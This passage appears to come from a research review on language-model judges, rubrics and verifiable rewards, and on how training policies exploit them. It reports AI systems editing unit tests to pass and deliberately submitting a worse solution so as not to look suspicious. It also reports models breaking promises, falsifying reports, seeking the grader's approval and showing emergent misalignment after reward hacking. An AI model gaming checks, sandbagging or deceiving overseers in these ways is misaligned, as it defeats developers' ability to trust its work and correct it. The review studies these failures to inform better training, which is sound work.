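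One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and no such probability. A rubric written by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave full credit on prevention for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials had found a benefit because no trials existed. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The error was in the rubric, so even a perfect judge would have scored the false answer higher.

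The share of rubrics that attackers exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. On those tasks, attackers never exploited rubrics made directly from the certificates, but the test partly guaranteed this result because it used the same certificates to determine which answers were dishonest.

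Detailed criteria sometimes helped the attacker. A single generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging failed on 64% of the 45 hard tasks. Task-specific rubrics written by seven of the 11 models failed more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a criterion such as "state the threshold" exactly which unsupported claim to make. Asking the rubric writer to reward faithfulness to the evidence lowered the failure rate from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. The improvements for two other models were smaller and statistically uncertain.

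These percentages depend heavily on the model that checks for dishonesty. When Qin and colleagues kept the same set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores and changed only that model, the exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Results also vary between rubrics for the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks some of them failed and others did not.

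No one trained a policy in this study, and an attacker that reads the rubric and tries to beat it is a much harsher test than ordinary sampling. In a smaller experiment on 18 of the hard tasks, a model that had never seen the rubric wrote five answers to each question. The answer with the highest rubric score was dishonest on 28% of the tasks, compared with 44% for an answer chosen at random. Whenever at least one of the five answers was honest, the highest-scoring answer was honest.

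Picking the best of five answers is very mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of only about 0.8 by the formula that Gao and colleagues used. The same rubrics can therefore favour honesty among ordinary answers and still reward dishonesty in answers written to exploit them. Training lies between these two cases, because the policy is not shown the rubric but over thousands of attempts can learn what the rubric rewards.

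### Answers copied from the source

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers questions using retrieved documents. Developers of these systems often use judges that are given no correct answer and check mainly whether the documents support the response. A sentence copied from the documents passes that check even if it doesn't answer the question.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a reward for this kind of faithfulness went from copying 39% of its text to copying 73%, while its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Rewarding support from the source discourages a policy from saying anything of its own. The medical rubrics, by contrast, had nearly tripled the length of answers, because rewarding coverage encourages a policy to say more.

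*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) found that such copying can make answers much less accurate. The experiments trained models on simple measures of word overlap that stand in for what these judges look for, so they show the effect of rewarding those qualities but don't show a policy exploiting a judge directly. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the trained policies answered 21% of the questions correctly, compared with 51% for the original model, counting only answers that the model stated itself. A judge without the correct answers would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful.

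The judge's average score could hide part of the problem because it leaves out answers that received no score. A widely used faithfulness measure from the RAGAS toolkit returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions.

Penalizing bad formatting, a common remedy, made copying worse. In an experiment with six matched random seeds, policies trained with the penalty had a copying rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for policies trained with only a text-cleaning step. Copying did the most harm when it replaced the answer, and only added clutter when it came after the answer.

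## What does a model take over from the judge that trains it?

Training can pass a judge's mistakes, uncertainty and preferences on to a policy even if the policy never learns to exploit the judge. Developers who use a judge because they have no answer key hope that training will also pass on its knowledge.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested what policies carry over from training to new questions. In 814 runs, they trained two small policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. In each run, they trained the policy with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, then tested it on about 750 new ones.

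The graders differed in ability and in access to a reference answer. Five were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters that judged answers without a reference. Others were an answer key, a reference-based judge, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, which also judged without a reference.

### Knowledge about single answers

Policies learned to repeat wrong answers that a lenient judge had accepted, but mostly on the questions they were trained on. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

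Correct verdicts did not carry over much better. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the same policy before training. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the earlier policy and counted it as abstaining where its answers agreed least, matching the trained policy's number of abstentions. They scored both from 0 to 100, with 50 points for "I don't know". Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it and those trained with the reference-based judge 1.0 above, but both of these differences could be noise.

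Training corrected some answers to new questions. With the answer key as grader, 1.5 answers per hundred went from wrong to right, while 1.3 went from right to wrong. Similar changes occurred when the grader had no information about the correct answers and rewarded the policy for giving its most common answer from before training. After allowing for those changes, the gain from the grader's information was 0.4 correct answers per hundred with the answer key, 0.8 with Sonnet and 1.2 with the reference-based judge.

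This is because a reward can only reinforce answers the policy already gives, and the grader is not available when the policy answers a new question. The policy's own confidence is still available, and training led the policy to use it in a single attempt, which would otherwise have taken 32 attempts and a vote.

The form of an answer carried over to new questions much more readily, because it doesn't depend on the question. In all eight runs with a grader that favoured long answers, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions.

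### Doubt about a kind of question

At its default setting, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the answers the policies gave before training, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter by raising the probability of correctness required to accept an answer. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the policy's pre-training answers.

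The Qwen judge accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96. Before training, Llama correctly answered 12 of the training set's 17 questions about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

Before training, Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states that weren't in the training set. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, including the Roman Empire, whose capital it had named as Rome in all 32 attempts. It still answered questions about present-day countries such as Kazakhstan. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the states for which it had given that answer, so training had not erased the capitals.

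Under GRPO, a judge's rejections teach a policy to abstain. Suppose seven of eight responses name Belgrade as the capital of Yugoslavia and the eighth is "I don't know". The advantage of "I don't know" is −2.47 if the judge accepts Belgrade and +2.47 if the judge rejects it. At 32 questions per step, each training question came up about five times, so the policy had only a few dozen chances to learn to abstain on questions about former states.

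To show that those few verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its rejections on the training questions. They then changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states. The table gives the share of the other former-state capitals that the policy had known and now refused.

| Source of the copied rejections | Policy | None of the 12 rejected | Four rejected | All 12 rejected |
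|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge, strictest setting | Llama | 31% | 85% | 97% |
| Mistral judge, strictest setting | Qwen | 15% | 41% | 76% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the answer key | Llama | 5% | – | 90% |

The 31% in the first row shows that strictness alone causes some refusals. In the last row, the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and the policy abstained on only 6% to 8% of all new questions. Even so, whether the policy kept the category depended on 12 verdicts.

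The policies also exaggerated differences in how often their judges rejected different kinds of answer. One judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy it trained refused 89% and 5%, respectively.

### Why the loss is hard to see

Yue and Vance compared policies trained with strict judges to policies trained on the answer key plus random rejections, which abstained equally often. Of every hundred new questions, the judges' policies refused 25.5 whose answers they had known, and the comparison policies refused 26.6. The totals were close because the judges' policies refused more of the questions their judges doubted and fewer of the other questions. A developer who tracked only accuracy and the abstention rate would have missed this difference, which appears only when the results are broken down by kind of question.

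Using several judges did not help either. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers, and the resulting policies lost 85% and 95% of the category. Voting couldn't cancel the errors because the judges mostly rejected the same correct answers. When one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer on PopQA, the dataset that contained the capitals, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

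An answer key can cause refusals too. On another dataset, a simple text match against the key rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. These rejections affected all kinds of question, and Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions of every kind.

The grader with no knowledge of the answers avoided most of this. It treated the policy's own most common answer as correct if at least 20 of 32 attempts agreed, and otherwise rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way scored, on average, within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and refused only about a tenth of the questions about capitals of former states. The method needs some labelled questions to set the agreement threshold, because an overconfident policy will often repeat the same wrong answer. Policies trained with a better grader, Sonnet, scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own votes and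 kept answering the questions about capitals.

These results come from short answers and small policies, trained with a strong KL penalty. Without the penalty, between 22% and 94% of the policies' answers to new questions changed. Capitals may also have been an unusually easy pattern to learn, since 142 of the 750 training questions had the form "What is the capital of X?". However, the same effect appeared with questions asking which country something is in. Llama refused 83% of the new questions of this type that it had reliably answered before, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections. Yue and Vance did not test long answers. They tried one other task, deciding when to refuse requests, but the judges' rejections did not cluster by category, so it is still unknown whether the effect occurs there.

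### Taste in writing

In September 2026, Meta researcher Jason Weston announced a fix for judges that reward bad writing with the words "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). "Slop" is a common name for low-quality AI writing.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged which version was better, reading each pair in both orders. They chose the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 generated for each section, the AI version scored higher every time.

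Li and colleagues treat these verdicts as errors because the originals come from papers by human experts that they selected for high quality. It is reasonable to assume that the originals are better, but they don't report a blind test in which readers chose between the originals and the replacements. The comparison shows that the judges' verdicts differ from what experts published, but it doesn't establish that readers would agree with the experts.

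The originals may have lost because the rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A section that retold the whole paper therefore scored well, while one whose author had deliberately left things out lost points. The medical rubrics that made answers nearly three times as long had the same bias towards including things. Here a length limit kept the sections short, but the bias still affected their content.

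Li and colleagues address this problem by learning rubrics from expert writing. One model writes rubrics according to a set of instructions, and another revises the instructions so that the expert's text outscores the AI's by as much as possible. On held-out papers, the AI's text scored an average of 4.2 points higher before the revision, and the expert's scored 2.8 points higher after it. The revised rubrics reward selection and economy more than coverage. They then used these rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO.

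The human evidence that this improved the writing is 38 blind comparisons in tests the researchers ran themselves. When they judged sections of their own papers, they preferred the trained model 16 times to 2. In story writing, the trained model won 19 to 1. Both tests compared it only with the same Qwen model before training, not with a human original or a stronger model. The lopsided results make some improvement likely, but they don't justify the word "solved". On Wikipedia sections, the model's rubric score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10 and GPT-5.6 scored 8.9.

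The learned rubrics also had gaps. After the first round of training on paper sections, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained with, higher than the human originals. On a second set of rubrics, it scored 7.0, while the untrained model scored 10.4. Some of that drop was expected, because the second set was meant to expose the trained policy's remaining faults. But if training had simply improved the policy's writing, its score shouldn't have fallen so far below the untrained model's.

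In the story training, the model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. When Li and colleagues added a program that rewarded resemblance to the human text in features such as sentence length, the average fell to about 20. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without the program, so it had not reflected the problem with the longer sentences.

### Judges that favour familiar text

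Judges also tend to favour their own writing. The clearest recent measurement is in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team each answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Both ranks are for the same text, so a model can't appear biased just because it writes good answers.

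All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges had scored the answers on five broad criteria before ranking them, but the average bias was about the same (1.26 places) on a sample of 100 questions without the criteria. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. The researchers had not finished collecting physicians' ratings, so the study can't show whether models overrate their own answers or underrate the other models'.

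Breaking quality into yes-or-no criteria doesn't remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. Among responses that broke an instruction, 11 of 12 judges were more likely to pass their own than those of unrelated models. They were at most about 1.5 times as likely to do so, and the difference was statistically clear for only two judges.

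Pombal and colleagues tested judges on HealthBench, whose criteria no program can check, by comparing each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of five judges from different model families. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and the smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11. The Llama models did not favour themselves. Self-favouring was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, which suggests that a judge's preferences matter more when a criterion leaves more to its discretion.

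Familiarity may explain much of this. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four open model families. Each judged text from other models, including models in its own family, but never its own text. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. Judges also assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

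None of these three studies trained a policy, but GRPO's formula suggests how the bias would affect one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when a policy grades its own work, as in DeepSeek-V4, a bonus given equally to every response cancels out. A preference for familiar text would still affect training, because some responses are more typical of the model than others. If judges reward the most typical response in each group, the policy's writing would become more uniform. If the judge comes from another model family, the policy's style would move towards the judge's.

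### Whose standards fill the gaps

The objection that one score can't represent people who disagree applies to rubrics too, although people can dispute a written criterion. Suppose a medical rubric rewards answers that are "suitably reassuring". Some patients want comfort, while others want to know the odds. The criterion doesn't specify how to handle this difference, so the judge's interpretation applies to every patient. If the judge's slight preference for comfort grows in training, as its doubts about former states did, the policy could end up reassuring almost everyone.

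Making a rubric more precise doesn't necessarily bring a judge closer to people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method that finds the clauses of a rubric on which judges disagree and rewrites them. The five judges then agreed more with one another, but not more with human annotators. Developers often take agreement between judges as a sign of a good rubric. For instance, *QUBRIC* (2026) compares two kinds of criteria partly by how consistently different judges apply them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, one kind scored 0.72 and the other 0.61. The choice of judge matters less with the higher-scoring kind, but the judges may share a reading that people would reject.

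People who grade also follow unwritten conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges came closest to human raters when a criterion described something visible in the text. Where a criterion's meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits, every language-model judge differed from the raters in the same direction. For example, the raters of one set of essays by language learners may have marked each essay against what other learners write, while a judge given only the criterion and the essay has no such comparison. The paper can't separate this explanation from others, such as a reluctance to give top marks. If this explanation is right, writing the conventions into the rubric would help.

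Experts and judges can disagree about research plans too. Goel and colleagues, whose rubric-trained model wrote plans that experts preferred, checked 100 comparisons that had each been made by three experts. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the experts' majority only 50% of the time, hardly better than chance, while the majority of three judges agreed with the experts' majority 69% of the time. On individual criteria, the judges nearly always confirmed the failures that experts found, but they also failed plans that experts had passed. Goel and colleagues think the experts gave more credit for partly meeting a criterion, a question of standards that the written criteria hadn't settled.

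*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tests more directly whose judgments the judges reflect by comparing their ratings with those of different demographic groups. Judges matched some groups better than others, both with and without a description of whom they should represent. Telling a judge to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect on average in models trained to follow instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that adding such an instruction will bring a judge's ratings closer to those of a group it matches poorly.

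Choosing the judges also means choosing the standards. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel altered 18.5% of its decisions relative to a balanced panel. With Meta's expert-aligned rubrics, the standards depend instead on which examples are chosen. For stories, Li and colleagues learned their rubrics from the writing of authors with credentials such as Pulitzer and Nobel prizes. Readers who prefer plain thrillers had no say in that choice, but they can see whose writing set the standard.

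## Do program-checked rewards avoid reward hacking?

Policies also hack rewards checked by programs, particularly when they write code on a computer that also holds the tests. This happens even though the result of a test doesn't depend on writing style or on a judgement about whether patients want comfort or odds. Reward hacking was therefore already a problem with verifiable rewards before language-model judges were introduced.

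### Policies that tamper with tests

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a post in June 2025 titled "Recent frontier models are reward hacking". A year later, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

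Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. The model accessed a task's correct labels without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Training on program checks alone can produce reward hacking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks. Unit tests decided the reward, and nothing supervised how the models passed them. Both models learned to modify the test files.

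Developers can measure the tendency with impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Impossible task | Instruction against hacking | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding | Yes | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | No | 13.3% | 24.0% |
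| Using a computer's graphical interface | Yes | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. The instruction nearly halved Mythos Preview's hacking on coding tasks. It reduced the older Opus 4.6's hacking much less, and that model hacked more often on the graphical tasks with the instruction than without it.

The problem extends beyond one developer and beyond code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models on coding and non-coding tasks and found that all of them exploited loopholes, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least often. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increased the rate of exploitation.

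*The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Some agents cheated even though their own reasoning mentioned the instruction not to.

### A test suite is a proxy

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the test suite tries three lists. A function that stores the three sorted lists and returns the matching one passes every test, so it earns the same reward as a function that really sorts. Adding a fourth list would make the first function fail, but one that stores four answers would pass. The tests are a proxy for sorting any list, just as a rubric's criteria are a proxy for answering the question well.

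This weakness exists even when the checking program makes no mistakes. For example, Wen and colleagues trained a policy on two easy unit tests per problem, and it learned to write convincing but incorrect programs.

The second weakness is that the policy may have access to its grader. A coding agent needs permission to edit files and run commands, so it may be able to edit the tests and scoring script, which are files too. A policy that can only write text can't change the answer key, but it can mislead a judge through the response being graded. A coding agent may still have many more ways to influence its grader than a model that writes essays.

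Competition mathematics is close to the ideal case for a program check, because the correct number is nearly all that the developer wants from the final answer and the policy has no files to edit. Even there, a correct guess based on faulty reasoning earns the same reward as a proof. In software development, a program can check less of what the developer wants, and the policy can edit files. Reliable rewards in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that rewards for coding agents are reliable, although both count as RLVR.

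### Gains without information

In 2025, Shao and colleagues showed that benchmark scores can rise even when the reward used in training contains no information. Higher scores therefore don't prove that a reward is good, though developers often cite them in its defense.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. That is nearly three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi. Llama and OLMo2, two other model families, improved little or got worse with random rewards.

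If a coin toss decides each reward, correct and incorrect responses have the same expected advantage, zero, so the effects of the rewards should cancel out over many updates. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why they didn't.

One explanation is that GRPO caps how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the cap is 20%. A token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but the cap never limits the rise of a token at 90%, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Rewards given by chance can therefore raise common tokens freely while the cap limits rare ones, which strengthens the policy's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which may have helped it on these problems.

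The second explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that Qwen can't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that rewards for wrong answers also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy. The instruction-tuned version of the model gained only marginally. The base model was much less accurate with the official chat template than without it, and much of its apparent learning only recovered that lost accuracy.

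*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, which showed no such signs, accuracy rose only slightly, and it rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

The third explanation is that stronger models gain more from random rewards. Its supporters argue that the bias from the cap is too small to carry a signal, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares the process to methods that make a model more certain of what it already tends to write. It also notes that researchers have found contamination only in Qwen's test sets, such as MATH-500, and not in the data used for this training. This reply is weak when success is measured on MATH-500 itself, but contamination can't explain gains on problems a model hasn't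 seen.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same responses with the same random rewards, yet the outcomes differed. The model being trained must therefore have mattered too. The prompts also mattered, since training on random tokens that contained no hint of a task produced little improvement.

The causes are still disputed, but a rise in accuracy after training doesn't show that the reward was informative, especially if the benchmark is older than the model. A developer needs a control run with a reward that contains no information about the answers. In Yue and Vance's experiments, such a reward accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

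This applies to training with judges too. Many of the experiments on judges and rubrics used Qwen policies. Comparing two rewards, such as rubrics and direct scoring, on the same policy is fairly safe because any gain that doesn't depend on the reward should appear with both. A policy's gain over its own starting point is weaker evidence that the reward caused it.

### From test hacking to wider misbehaviour

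A policy that learns to cheat on tests writes bad code, and it may also misbehave on other tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study led by Monte MacDiarmid at Anthropic, in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because no one directly rewarded the wider misbehaviour.

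*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same connection between hacking and misalignment. Misalignment scores rose clearly at about the point in training when a model began to hack, and models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. The timing makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning in general caused the increase.

One possible reason is that a model that hacks has learned to treat winning the grader's approval as separate from doing the task its developers wanted. Inoculation prompting addresses this by presenting the hack as acceptable in the training prompt, so a model that hacks is no longer going against its instructions. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with such prompts still hacked but scored about as well on alignment as models that had never hacked.

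The researchers then tried to achieve the same effect without the prompts by first training a model on invented documents which said that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief, defended it under hostile questioning and in debate, and described its own hacks more favourably. But the misalignment still spread, so a belief that a model can state and defend may have little effect on what it learns from rewards.

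Inoculation prompts also have limits. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue. A test without that cue would miss the misalignment. Højmark and colleagues therefore describe inoculation as a partial remedy.

In the Anthropic study, this misbehaviour began with rewards for coding, which RLVR's advocates regarded as one of the safest places to use reinforcement learning. A hackable program check can evidently cause harm outside its own task, as critics feared a hackable preference score would in RLHF.

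### Do models aim at the grader?

Critics of RLHF also worried that a policy trained on approval would come to pursue approval. Reward hacking alone doesn't show that this has happened, because a model might add a marker that makes Python's testing tool skip every difficult test, only because that habit earned rewards in the past. Højmark and colleagues use the term "reward-seeking" for a broader behavior, in which the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker may never cheat if it thinks the grader rewards honest work.

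That makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because it looks like helpfulness whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. A prompt that sets the user's request against what the grader rewards sometimes exposes it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, describes a prompt that asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But capable models often recognise such a conflict as a test. One checkpoint chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

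Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed through further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, which described a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in Python code, while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. A second version reverses the two preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each version, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that didn't mention either preference:

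gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate when the leadership wants them

If 70% of the first copy's programs use single quotes and 40% of the second copy's do, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. Copies that followed only the leadership's preference would produce a negative gap. The opposing preference is necessary because a model told only the grader's preference might follow it to help users, on the assumption that they share it.

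To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this version had learned its preference poorly, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. Changes in the gap are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute size.

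They then tested four checkpoints from a single capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't one of the two parties, so the later models hadn't simply become better at following any authority they had read about. The trend was strong on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

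Another experiment tested honesty instead of punctuation. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the task then turned out to be impossible without it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means and the leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
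|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise close to 87% of the time, so the documents that favoured completion changed little, while those that favoured honesty made it keep its promise. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might conclude that the late checkpoint was the more honest of the two. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

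Models that had learned to hack program checks were also more sensitive to the grader. When choosing between two ways of building a list in Python, Redwood's test-editing version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose less, from 2 points to 15. None of the documents mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so their training had affected more than those specific behaviours.

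Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders became more common over training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward. This drop shows that awareness of the grader affected the model's behaviour, but not that the model wanted to please the grader.

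The evidence for a general trend is still thin, because it comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and found none. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to make their documents work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't instill the intended beliefs. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* failed too, which is another reason for caution about the method. However, weak beliefs would tend to hide reward-seeking, so they can't easily explain the late o3 checkpoint's strong reaction.

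### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread in training without earning any reward itself. Suppose four of a policy's eight responses are correct, and three of the correct responses and one of the wrong ones mention the grader in their reasoning. GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of +0.94 and each wrong one −0.94. If we score the trait as 1 for responses that mention the grader and 0 for the rest, the average product of trait and advantage is (3 − 1) × 0.94 / 8, or about 0.23. This average is positive, so reinforcing correct answers also makes mentions of the grader more common.

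This is the logic of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates a trait's spread to its covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested it on a simple simulated policy trained with GRPO. A trait that the reward ignored became more common when positively correlated with quality and rarer when negatively correlated, closely matching the equation's predictions. A trait couldn't change if no available action displayed it, just as a policy can't learn a trick it never produces.

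*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a training run reinforces 1,000 successful responses. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can receive all 1,000 reinforcements. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can receive only 10, while reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader rewards, can still receive all 1,000. In the mathematical toy model behind the hypothesis, reward-seeking needs more varied training to take over if it is rarer at the start, but enough variety can compensate for a very low starting rate.

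If this is right, one of the usual replies to critics of RLHF is less reassuring. Casper and colleagues suggested that training on a wider range of situations would help a policy learn the right goal. Such training does penalise tricks that work only in some situations, but it can't separate reward-seeking from a real intention to help if both earn the same reward everywhere.

Doing what the user wants also works across environments, so the argument doesn't show that training must favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where graders make mistakes or where thinking about the grader makes success more likely. It therefore still matters how accurate the graders are and how often a policy can work out what they check.

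### Program errors and judge errors

Most of the evidence on reward-seeking can't show whether program checks or judges cause more of it. Redwood's two models were trained on unit tests, so their results concern program checks. The o3 results concern a whole training run, and Højmark and colleagues don't separate the effects of its graders. The theoretical work applies to any reward. The evidence therefore doesn't justify saying that program checks had stopped models from learning to aim at approval, or that judges brought the problem back.

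Judges can fail even when the truth is known. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to look for hidden behaviour that the researchers had planted in other models. When the reward scored each investigation separately as a success or a failure, the auditor learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewarding it for how concerning its findings looked taught it to make up alarming ones. A score that compared two investigations of the same model worked better.

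The two kinds of grader differ more in how developers can repair them. A program makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input. If a checker accepts answers above 10,000 that are off by one, correcting the comparison removes that error, and rerunning the checker on old responses shows which rewards were wrong. A judge's errors are harder to list because they depend on the wording of both the response and the judge's instructions. Liu and colleagues' gold judge rewarded the trick even when specifically warned about it.

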